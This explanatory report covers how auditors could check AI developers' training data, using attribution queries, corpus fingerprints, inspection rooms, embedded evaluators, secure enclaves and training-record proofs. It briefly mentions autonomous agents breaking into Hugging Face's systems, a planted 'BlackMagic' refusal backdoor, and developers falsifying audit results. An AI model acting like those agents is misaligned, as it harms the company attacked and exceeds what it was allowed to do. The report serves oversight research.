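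A developer could also limit what the system returns. It could mark some data as shareable, such as Common Crawl or Wikipedia, and leave everything else out of the results. Or it could name each source, such as a book or website, without showing the text. Cheng and colleagues think developers would most likely combine the two if they ever opened attribution to the public.

Both limits would make the results much less useful to an auditor. Anyone can already look at Common Crawl, but an auditor has no other way to examine the private archives and user conversations that a system would hide if it dropped unshareable data. Giving only source names would keep those items in the results, but the names could be too vague to act on. If the system names a parenting forum with millions of posts, the auditor still doesn't know what the model learned there.

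Developers have good reasons to refuse. The results contain training data, so all their usual reasons for secrecy apply. Cheng and colleagues add that many of the benefits to the public would be drawbacks for the developer, since authors could find their work in the results and critics could hold the company responsible for using bad sources. They also doubt that many people outside AI research would want the service. They expect a few developers to offer it as a selling point and most to keep it as a private tool for improving their models.

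There is a little evidence of demand for attribution in music. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing music generators give users no way to see which training songs influenced a result. The team's prototype shows the training songs most similar to a generated one, and the 26 people who tried it were overwhelmingly positive. But it measures only similarity, and people who enjoy a free tool in a half-hour study might not pay for it.

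Cheng and colleagues thought governments were very unlikely to require public access. They expected that the United States would not want to help Chinese competitors, and that the European Union, though it cares more about transparency, would face strong resistance from industry. They also thought attribution was too specialised to interest regulators. However, they considered it plausible that a future law would open training data to auditors, for whom attribution queries would be useful. They estimated that once a developer had an accurate attribution system of its own, the developer could open it to outsiders within three to six months.

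Auditors currently get much less access than this. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An auditor working under those terms could not even collect the outputs needed to begin an attribution query.

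### One query from start to finish

In the honey case, a query might go as follows:

1. The auditor chooses the output. With the chatbot's search tool switched off, the auditor asks about the baby's cough 200 times in different wordings and finds that 30 replies recommend honey. The auditor picks a typical one and records the exact version of the model.
2. The auditor turns the output into a measure. To focus the query on the mistake, the auditor asks about a contrast: *f* = log-probability of "give a spoonful of honey" − log-probability of "never give honey before age one", both in reply to the same question.
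3. The two sides agree in advance on the attribution method and on which stages of training the index covers.
4. The developer's system compares the gradient of *f* with its index of stored gradients. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the number of search steps would grow only with the logarithm of the number of items. A query would take longer than writing the reply did, but a large company could afford it.
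5. The system returns, for example, the 50 highest-ranked items with their scores, their sources and the stage of training in which the developer used them.

Suppose the list contains the home-remedies page, a dozen near-copies of it, several forum threads about coughs and a page about beekeeping. If the developer is honest, the auditor now knows that the developer trained on all of these. The auditor also has an estimate of which ones pushed the model towards honey and away from the warning. The auditor can't conclude that the model would have given the right advice without them, because influence scores only roughly predict the results of retraining. A page missing from the list may also still be in the corpus.

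A ranking will also list 50 top documents when none of them caused the answer. If the model recommends honey because human judges in post-training preferred short, reassuring answers, an index of pretraining text will still return 50 documents about honey and coughs. The auditor can partly guard against this with a control query, such as the same question about a three-year-old, for whom honey is reasonable. If the same pages top both lists, the model probably learned about honey and coughs in general from them, and the auditor has to look elsewhere for the source of the mistake.

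Some outputs may have no source to find. MIT researchers found that for image generators trained on large datasets, the question of whose work went into a picture may often have no answer, according to WebWire's press release *When AI art has no author* (August 2026). The same may be true of text when a model learns the same thing from thousands of pages. Attribution is also much harder when the cause is subtle and spread across the dataset, as Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* (2026).

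If the developer returned only shareable items, the auditor might see only the pages ranked 3rd, 9th and 14th. The auditor would at least need to know how many items the developer had left out and how high they ranked. Otherwise the auditor could see a list of harmless web pages without learning that a licensed archive had more influence than all of them.

### Asking only whether a text is in the corpus

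A much simpler service would tell an auditor whether the developer used a given text. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes that developers publish a compact record of their corpus for this purpose. The paper's version uses a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. The developer splits each document into consecutive 50-character strings, uses several hash functions to convert each string into positions in the row, and sets those bits to 1.

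To check the honey page, the auditor hashes every overlapping run of 50 characters in it. If any of a run's bits is 0, the developer never added that run. If all of them are 1, the developer probably did, but about one unused run in 1,000 will match by accident because other strings have set the same bits. A page of 1,000 characters has 951 runs, so the auditor should expect about one accidental match even if the developer added none of them.

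Marone and Van Durme therefore look for chains of matches that start exactly 50 characters apart, the spacing that would result if the developer had cut up the same text. A page of that length has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing a chain of three by accident. A copied passage of at least 99 characters always contains one complete string, wherever the developer made the cuts. The filter can't detect a paraphrase, and a few changed words will break a chain.

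The record for the Pile took up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the data, and one machine built it in about 12 hours. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would need about 1.4 terabytes, at 14 bits for every 50 characters and roughly four characters per token, or around 700 times less than the petabyte that Cheng and colleagues estimate for an attribution index. The auditor can also run the check privately, whereas a developer that answers attribution queries sees every question.

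Marone and Van Durme point out that closed developers could publish such a record because it contains hashes and no text, although repeated guessing can still reveal some information. Some open developers have gone further. *StarCoder* (2023), which introduces an open model for writing code, describes a public 26-gigabyte record of this kind and a public search engine for the full training dataset. The law doesn't push closed developers to do the same. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that California's AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works, and that the European Commission's advice to answer rightsholders' questions about particular domains is not binding.

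OLMoTrace, the text-matching tool for the open OLMo models, is the closest thing to a working service for attribution queries. Given a chatbot's reply, it finds every stretch that appears word for word in the training corpus, keeps the longest and rarest ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks these by the words they share with the whole conversation (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). The corpus has 4.6 trillion tokens and includes post-training data, but a search takes about 4.5 seconds on a single machine with no graphics processors. Any developer with its full training data could run the same system, so computing cost does not explain why closed models lack one.

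The search works less well on edited code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables often stops OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first for passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks the match.

| Service | Was this item in the data? | What is the corpus made of? | Did the developer filter as it claims? | Did this data cause the behaviour? |
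|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Portrait | Yes, for exact text | No | Can disprove a claim to have removed a text | No |
| OLMoTrace | Yes, for wording the model repeats | No | Can disprove a claim, if the model repeats the text | No, but suggests candidates |
| Attribution query, full results | Yes, for returned items | No | Can disprove a claim, for returned items | An estimate |
| Attribution query, shareable data only | Only for shareable items | No | Only for shareable items | An incomplete estimate |
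| Attribution query, source names only | For the source, not the text | No | Rarely | An estimate for each source |

None of these services gives the composition of the corpus. Even if an auditor looked up 1,000 pages of paediatric guidance in a Data Portrait and found 600 of them, the corpus could still contain more text from parenting forums than from those pages.

### What outsiders can do without the developer's help

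An auditor could train a stand-in for the closed model, called a proxy, and compute attribution scores on it instead of asking the developer for them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They trained various proxies on the same data as a target model, computed attribution scores on each proxy, and checked those scores against the target using the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

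| Target | Proxy | Proxy's size relative to the target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | The same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | A deeper version of the same design | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18, a related design | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | A plain network with a different design | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 (text) | The same design | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2, a smaller version | 0.66 | 0.16 |
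| GPT-2 | A tiny GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A proxy model that shared the target's design did nearly as well as a copy of the target, even when its size was quite different, but a proxy with a different design gave scores that were close to useless. Training the proxy to imitate the target's answers made almost no difference, so chat access doesn't make up for not knowing the design.

Nearly all language models are transformers, so an auditor could guess the broad family of a frontier model, but that may not be enough. ResNet-18 and ResNet-9 belong to the same family and are almost the same size, but one scored 0.10 and the other 0.28. Scores for GPT-2 were also low, even with a perfect copy of the model, and GPT-2 is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

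The larger obstacle is that the auditor needs the full training data to train a proxy. Zhang and colleagues assume the auditor has it, partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require disclosure. But the summaries required by the Act describe the data without providing it. If an auditor did obtain the corpus, the proxy method would have the advantage that the developer could not alter the scores, because it would have no part in computing them.

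Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Daunce*, report the first attribution on closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. They used the fine-tuning service OpenAI offers its customers. Their method fine-tunes several copies of the model on random parts of a dataset and records each copy's loss on every example and on the query. An example gets a high score if its loss rises and falls with the query's loss across the copies.

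The researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 exam questions, 500 of which taught a model to refuse to answer whenever the word "BlackMagic" appeared. When they traced a refusal, the top-ranked examples consistently included some of the planted ones. They show sample queries for the OpenAI models but don't report overall accuracy. The method can trace behaviour only to the customer's own fine-tuning examples, so it could help a hospital that had fine-tuned a chatbot, but it can't identify pages in OpenAI's training corpus.

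### Could a developer falsify the scores?

An auditor who receives a list of scores has to trust that the developer computed them honestly. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, give the example of a developer that pays data suppliers in proportion to their scores. If the developer halves every score, it also halves its bill. (Suppliers can cheat too. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, showed that one of several organisations training a model together could inflate its own score by adding a few synthetic examples, without making the model less accurate.)

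If a developer halved every score, an auditor could still identify the most influential pages but would measure only half of the honey page's true influence. A developer could also lower the score of only one embarrassing source.

Karchmer and colleagues judge scores by how well they predict retraining. Take a random subset of the training data, and let *xᵢ* be 1 if item *i* is in it and −1 if not. With scores *a₁*, *a₂* and so on,

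predicted behaviour = *a₁x₁* + *a₂x₂* + … + *aₙxₙ*,

and the error is the average squared difference between this prediction and what a model trained on that subset actually does.

The auditor could measure the error by retraining on a sample of subsets, but this would not reveal the halving. An error of 0.22 might be the lowest that any scores could achieve, because some behaviour depends on combinations of items that no sum of separate scores can capture. Or honestly reported scores might have had an error of 0.022. The auditor therefore needs to know the lowest possible error, ideally without computing the best scores, which takes a lot of computation.

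An auditor can estimate the error that remains even with the best attribution scores by training pairs of models on subsets of the data that overlap to different degrees, then measuring how closely each pair's behaviour agrees. If the items' effects simply add up, agreement falls in a straight line as the overlap shrinks. If items act in combination, the line bends, and the amount of bending gives the remaining error. For a tolerance of *ε* (the largest excess error the auditor will accept), this takes about 1/*ε*³ retrainings.

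The protocol passes most of that work to the developer:

1. The auditor sends the developer about 1/*ε*³ random subsets of the data, with the random seed to use for each, and secretly marks about 1/*ε*² of them for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns all the models along with its attribution scores.
3. The auditor repeats the training for the marked subsets and rejects everything if any model differs from the developer's.
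4. The auditor uses the developer's models to estimate the lowest possible error, then trains about 1/*ε*² more models to measure the error of the scores. If the two errors differ by more than the tolerance, the auditor rejects the scores.

If the developer faked 50 of 1,000 models, 100 random checks would catch at least one fake more than 99% of the time. If it faked only five, the checks would miss them all more than half the time, but so few fakes would hardly change the estimate. Karchmer and colleagues prove that the method works even against a developer with unlimited computing power. The number of retrainings does not depend on the size of the dataset, and it rises only slowly if the auditor wants to check scores for many outputs at once.

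The numbers still become very large when the tolerance is small. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

| Tolerance *ε* | Auditor's retrainings (1/*ε*²) | Developer's retrainings (1/*ε*³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0025 | 160,000 | 64,000,000 |

The last row shows what it would take to catch a developer hiding one important page. Suppose the honey page raises the probability of the bad advice by ten percentage points. Its score is 0.05, because *x* changes by 2 when the page goes from absent to present. If the developer reports a score of zero and each subset contains about half the data, the error rises by only 0.05², or 0.0025. A check with a tolerance of 0.01 would miss this, even though few pages would have so large an effect. The protocol is therefore better at catching a developer that distorts all its scores than one that hides a single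 source.

Each retraining is a complete training run on part of the corpus. For a frontier model, even the 100 runs in the first row would be far beyond any auditor's means, and the developer would have to do 1,000. The protocol also assumes that the auditor has the training data and code. An auditor who had both could search the corpus for the honey page, and would need the developer only for its computing power.

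Honest developers could fail the test too. Influence functions only approximate the best scores, so an auditor with a strict tolerance might reject scores computed in good faith. Training the same model twice on graphics processors can also produce slightly different weights. The auditor may have to compare the models' outputs instead, which makes small lies harder to detect.

The protocol is more realistic for small fine-tuning datasets. Researchers studying emergent misalignment retrained a seven-billion-parameter model 12 times for each selection of examples they tested, so a well-funded auditor could afford 100 short runs. Cheng and colleagues also expect attribution to be more accurate for fine-tuned models, because with fewer examples the developer can store longer gradients and search all of them exactly. They think a company would be more willing to disclose its fine-tuning examples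 than a frontier developer would be to open its corpus. If a health company had fine-tuned a chatbot on a few thousand sample answers, an auditor could ask which of them led to the honey advice and check the scores. But if the advice came from the underlying model's pretraining, the query would still return the most influential of the company's own examples, none of which would be the real source.

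## Can auditors examine the data without it leaving the developer's control?

An auditor who submits attribution queries sees only what the developer's system returns. To check those answers, or to investigate anything the system doesn't cover, the auditor needs access to the corpus itself. A developer that won't hand over a copy can let outsiders search the data on its premises, temporarily place them among its staff, or run their program on the data and release only the result. Lawyers have searched OpenAI's training data in a supervised room, and outside evaluators now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-known trials of running an outsider's program have used other kinds of data.

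### A room in San Francisco

The first outsiders to see OpenAI's training data were representatives of authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, who were suing the company for copyright infringement. According to Futurism, they had to view it in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet access.

*The New York Times* and other news organisations suing OpenAI in New York got a similar arrangement. The most detailed account is the plaintiffs' own, in a motion for sanctions they filed in July (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The *Times* had asked for a complete list of the items in the training datasets, and for documents about the use of its articles in training or fine-tuning. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the pretraining data for ChatGPT's models that it could find "after a reasonable search", an offer that did not cover post-training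 data.

At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room where it would provide laptops and the plaintiffs would run the searches themselves. The court ordered OpenAI to set this up and told the two sides to work out how the plaintiffs could search efficiently.

The plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and shut down searches that were still running. On 20 November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of two virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware). Yadav (2024), in *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, describes the erasure as accidental. The plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work, then spent another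 three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf.

The plaintiffs now allege that much of this was unnecessary because OpenAI had already searched for their content, partly in an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They say they learned the details only when a company witness testified for a second time in April 2026. In early 2025, OpenAI had replied that the Giraffe tool did not do what they were asking for, and that it had no existing tool for finding their intellectual property. The public copy of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind these allegations.

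Even by OpenAI's account, the room put the auditor in a weak position, because the developer owned the machines, decided which software ran on them and held the only copy of the results. Counting everything in the corpus about babies and coughs could take days of uninterrupted computing, whereas finding one home-remedies page takes a single search. An auditor would want written guarantees about software and running time, and a backup of the results that the developer's engineers can't change or delete.

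Inspectors also see only what the developer has kept. Book authors in the same litigation plan to file a motion over what they call OpenAI's destruction of data related to books. Privacy measures can also remove a lot. The news organisations and OpenAI settled on 20 million ChatGPT conversations after OpenAI objected to the cost of the 120 million requested. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI then redacted these conversations so heavily that the court called them "unusable". An auditor inspecting the user conversations in OpenAI's corpus could face the same problem.

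The plaintiffs could complain to a judge, which an ordinary auditor cannot do. The plaintiffs count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings before this one, and they want OpenAI to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the room. Few ordinary auditors could afford a dispute of that length.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works alongside the developer's staff can use the company's own tools and ask its engineers what the files mean. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic has given the team's six members company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can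 require redactions.

A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four assessors study how models behave or what happens inside them.

Whether these evaluators can examine training data depends on the company. Anthropic cites "training information" as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and says it gives evaluators deep access to such material instead. This suggests that METR can see some of this information, but the term could mean documents about the training process and not the corpus itself.

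OpenAI is more explicit about what assessors receive. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a company statement that lists "training and evaluation data" among the resources provided, depending on the evaluation's needs. Apollo is to get "relevant training data" and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. METR can sample records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including the model's attempts at its tasks. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal activity.

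| Evaluator | Training data | Redactions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access, but unclear whether this includes the corpus | Anthropic can require them | METR publishes its own assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | "Relevant" training data | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess |
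| Transluce at OpenAI | Transcripts from earlier training runs | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, covering released models only |

None of these terms guarantees a search of the pretraining corpus, so an evaluator might not be able to look for the honey page. But evaluators may see the part of training that public summaries describe worst. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will test the claim that training gave OpenAI's models no incentive to undermine their developers' control. With similar access, an evaluator could check whether reinforcement learning rewarded short, confident answers to worried parents.

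### Who decides what the public learns?

An evaluator may be unable to publish much of what it sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and explain which findings depended on that evidence.

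A company could make the same argument about the mix of data it trains on. An evaluator who traced the bad advice to parenting forums might then be allowed to publish that pretraining data contributed to it, but not to name the forums or give their share of the corpus. The public would have to trust the evaluator's finding without being able to check it, though this is still better than relying on the developer.

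The number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a company is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything or block the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but these METR researchers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had much less confidential evidence to quote.

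OpenAI has also loosened its terms. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing. Now OpenAI can request redactions, and assessors can explain how the redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo still can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

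*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's six-week pilot. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine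 whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them doing so.

Embedding also suits only a few organisations. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have a lot of access, with the many outside auditors, who are more independent but can see much less. A newspaper looking for its archive in the training data, or a hospital investigating a model's bad advice, can't expect to embed someone at OpenAI. The current embedded evaluators are there to study risks such as deception.

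The companies chose these evaluators and agreed the terms voluntarily. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Developers could not refuse them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

### How a secure enclave works

When auditors inspect a corpus in person, they have to trust the developer's machines, and the developer has to trust them because they can remember what they read. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer's processor, is meant to reduce the need for trust on both sides. The auditor sends a program to run in the enclave, and the program reads the data without the auditor seeing it.

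Normally, anyone who administers a computer can read whatever is in its memory. When an enclave starts, the processor reserves some memory for one program and its data. It then blocks everything else, including the operating system and the administrators, from reading or changing that memory. This is called isolation. The processor also encrypts the reserved memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so someone who copied the memory chips should get only scrambled data.

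The auditor also needs evidence that the right program is running, and gets it through remote attestation:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes hashes of the program and of the basic software beneath it. Changing a single character of the program would change its hash.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only this enclave holds the private key that decrypts it.
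3. The hardware signs the hashes and the public key with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The signed record is the attestation.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's published key, which shows that a genuine enclave produced it. The auditor then compares the hashes with those of the agreed program.

If everything matches, both sides can encrypt their files for that enclave and send them. Only the agreed program should be able to read them.

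### The honey audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol of this kind for testing models. An audit of a corpus could follow similar steps:

1. The auditor writes a program that looks for the home-remedies page and counts the documents that mention both honey and babies. It also counts how many of those contain warning words such as "botulism", and breaks the totals down by type of source and stage of training. The developer supplies some made-up data in the right format so the auditor can test the program.
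2. The developer reads the code, and the two sides agree on what may leave the enclave, for example one yes-or-no answer and 20 counts.
3. The developer starts the enclave with the program in it, and both sides check the attestation.
4. The developer encrypts the corpus for the enclave and loads it. The auditor does the same with anything it wants to hide from the developer, such as a list of other suspect pages.
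5. The program runs in a sandbox, here meaning a sealed-off part of the enclave from which it can't send anything out by itself.
6. The enclave releases the agreed answers with a signed record of the hashes of the program, the data and the result. It then shuts down and its memory is wiped.

Suppose the page is in the pretraining data, and 25,000 of the 40,000 documents that mention honey and babies also contain a warning word. These results answer the auditor's questions about presence and, for this one subject, composition. A second program could run the developer's filter on the unfiltered data and compare the result with the final corpus. To estimate whether the page caused the bad advice, the auditor would have to run an attribution method inside the enclave. This would require the model as well as the data, and far more computing power.

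The limit on output protects the developer even against a dishonest auditor. An auditor could hide at most four characters of text in a 32-bit count, so 20 counts could carry only about 80 characters out of the enclave in each run. That is negligible next to a whole corpus, but it could include a patient's name and diagnosis, so the developer would still want to read the code and limit the number of runs.

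The auditor gains some privacy as well, because the developer need not learn which pages are on the encrypted list.

### Trials so far

OpenMined, a nonprofit, has built software that lets outsiders study data they can't see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials. In one, in 2023, researchers wanted to know whether the video platform Dailymotion recommended sexually suggestive videos more than others. Dailymotion put data about its videos and recommendations on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to develop their code. It then reviewed their question and code, and allowed the code to run on the real data. The researchers found that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

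This trial is the closest to a training data audit, because an outsider's program ran on a company's private data and returned only the answer. But it did not use an enclave, so the researchers had to trust Dailymotion to run their code as written. A table of videos and recommendation levels is also much easier to analyse than trillions of tokens of text.

The other trial did use an enclave. Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions. Neither could see the other's material, though Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved. The evaluation took under two hours. None of the material was actually secret, since the model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public dataset. Beers and Toner consider the basic research problems solved, but expect the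 largest models to need significant engineering work.

Schnabl and colleagues measured what an enclave costs. Their prototype tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on three benchmarks of 500 prompts each, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic requests, but it did not inspect a training corpus.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
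| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Eight cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The model ran only about 10% slower in the enclave than on the same number of cores without one, but it cost about 2.2 times as much because the team had to rent a larger machine to make room for the enclave. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the usual way of running such a model, mainly because it used ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. The team also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave built around a graphics processor could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

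These overheads apply to running a language model, which an auditor doesn't need to do to search for a page or count words. For a corpus audit, memory is a more likely problem. Ten trillion tokens of English come to roughly 40 terabytes of text, and the enclaves in the prototype have no permanent storage, so the program would have to read the corpus in pieces or use many enclaves at once. Attribution would be much harder because a frontier model runs on many graphics processors together, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span more than one.

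### What the two sides still have to trust

An enclave is only as secure as its hardware. Schnabl and colleagues mention several known kinds of attack. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. Memory aliasing makes the processor treat two addresses as the same piece of memory, which can expose or alter protected data. Because an attestation identifies the software version, both sides can refuse to use a version with a known flaw.

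Attacks by someone who can open the machine are harder to defend against. Since 2025, several research groups have placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory and used them to read protected data or recover the secret keys that sign attestations. The chipmakers Intel and AMD replied that they do not design their enclaves to withstand these physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues' design relies on memory encryption to stop an attacker with physical access, so these results weaken one of its main assumptions.

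In a corpus audit, the person with physical access to the server might work for the developer. A developer that recovered a signing key from its own server could forge an attestation for a program that never ran and report whatever counts it liked. The auditor could insist on a machine in a neutral data centre, but then the developer would have to trust the data centre's staff not to open the machine and copy the corpus. A sealed server under joint supervision might satisfy both, but it would bring back some of the guards and locked doors that the enclave was supposed to replace.

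Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer, which controls the keys behind every attestation. The manufacturer in the prototype was Amazon, which also ran the cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because an attacker who broke into any one enclave could read the data.

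The developer can also refuse. In OpenMined's trials, the company could reject any question. Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to keep researchers out, and that the law should require them to accept important research. Their argument is convincing when auditors want only a modest count computed on a well-guarded machine. When the audit covers a whole frontier corpus, developers can reasonably object that the physical attacks are a security risk, though careful supervision of the site could reduce much of that risk.

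Even a perfect enclave can only show which program ran on which files, not whether the developer trained the model on those files or left other training data out.

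## How could an auditor know that the data shown is the data used?

Suppose an auditor runs an agreed search on the developer's files and does not find the home-remedies page that recommends honey for babies. The developer may have deleted the page the week before, left out part of the corpus, such as the synthetic data, or loaded the files from a different training run. Even an enclave would not reveal any of this.

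The auditor needs evidence that links the files to the model's weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines proof-of-training-data as any procedure by which a developer can convince an outsider which data produced a given set of weights. Attribution needs the same link, since even Karchmer and colleagues' protocol for verifying attribution scores takes the training data as given.

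Choi and colleagues test samples of a record that the developer keeps during training, instead of repeating the training and comparing the results. A government that repeated the training of every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The weights also wouldn't match exactly, because processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run and the differences build up.

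### Checking the training record

The record contains the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training. The auditor then does four things:

1. Recompute the random seed, which the developer had to derive from the data itself, and check that the starting weights and the order of the data follow from it.
2. Test whether the model at each checkpoint had memorized the data that the developer lists just before it.
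3. Measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints and look for unusual jumps.
4. Retrain a few segments, from one checkpoint to the next, and compare the result with the developer's.

For documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the seed is

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r*),

where *H* is a hash function and *r* is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character of one document changes the seed and reshuffles everything. A developer that decides after training to hide the honey page therefore can't just delete it from the list, because the checkpoints would no longer fit the order that the shorter list requires.

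The second test relies on a short-lived effect. Right after training on a document, a model predicts it unusually well, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it as

memorization of *d* = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*.

In an honest record, this is highest on average at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the document. The researchers saw this pattern in GPT-2 small, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in Pythia models with up to one billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in the larger models.

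The researchers also simulated several kinds of cheating. In one, they joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another, as a developer might do to hide the data used in the first half of the second run. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from the first run. Adding fake checkpoints to smooth the jump did not hide the switch, because the fake checkpoints failed the memorization test. The test could also detect when a developer had skipped some of the data it listed.

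Testing 1% of the data in this way adds about 1.3% to the compute used for training. Retraining segments takes additional compute, and the auditor needs hardware that can reproduce them. The auditor also has to see the data, the weights and the code, so the method does not protect the developer's secrets.

The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data, so nobody can compute a seed from that data in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that researchers have tested these methods very little and have not considered attacks hidden in the training code.

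### Why one missing page is hard to catch

Memorization tests work only on documents that the developer lists. If a developer leaves some training data off the list, the auditor doesn't know what to test for. The omitted data still changes the weights, so the auditor can detect it by retraining the segment of the run that used it. But a developer that planned ahead could compute the seed for the data order from the incomplete list, follow that order, and add the omitted data to a single batch.

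The chance of catching this depends on how many segments the auditor retrains. According to Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, the minimum number comes from the same formula as the chance of finding a poisoned document in a random sample. Suppose the record has 10,000 segments. If 10% are false, retraining 30 would catch at least one about 96% of the time. If the only false segment is the one with the honey page, retraining 30 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to retrain 9,500 segments, nearly the whole training run.

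Even then, the auditor might not notice the difference. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tried was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. A web page of 1,000 tokens is about 25,000 times smaller, and its effect could be too small to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor, since both can involve very little data.

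It is much better at detecting large omissions. A developer that hid a tenth of its corpus, or trained on a whole pirated library, would leave signs throughout the record.

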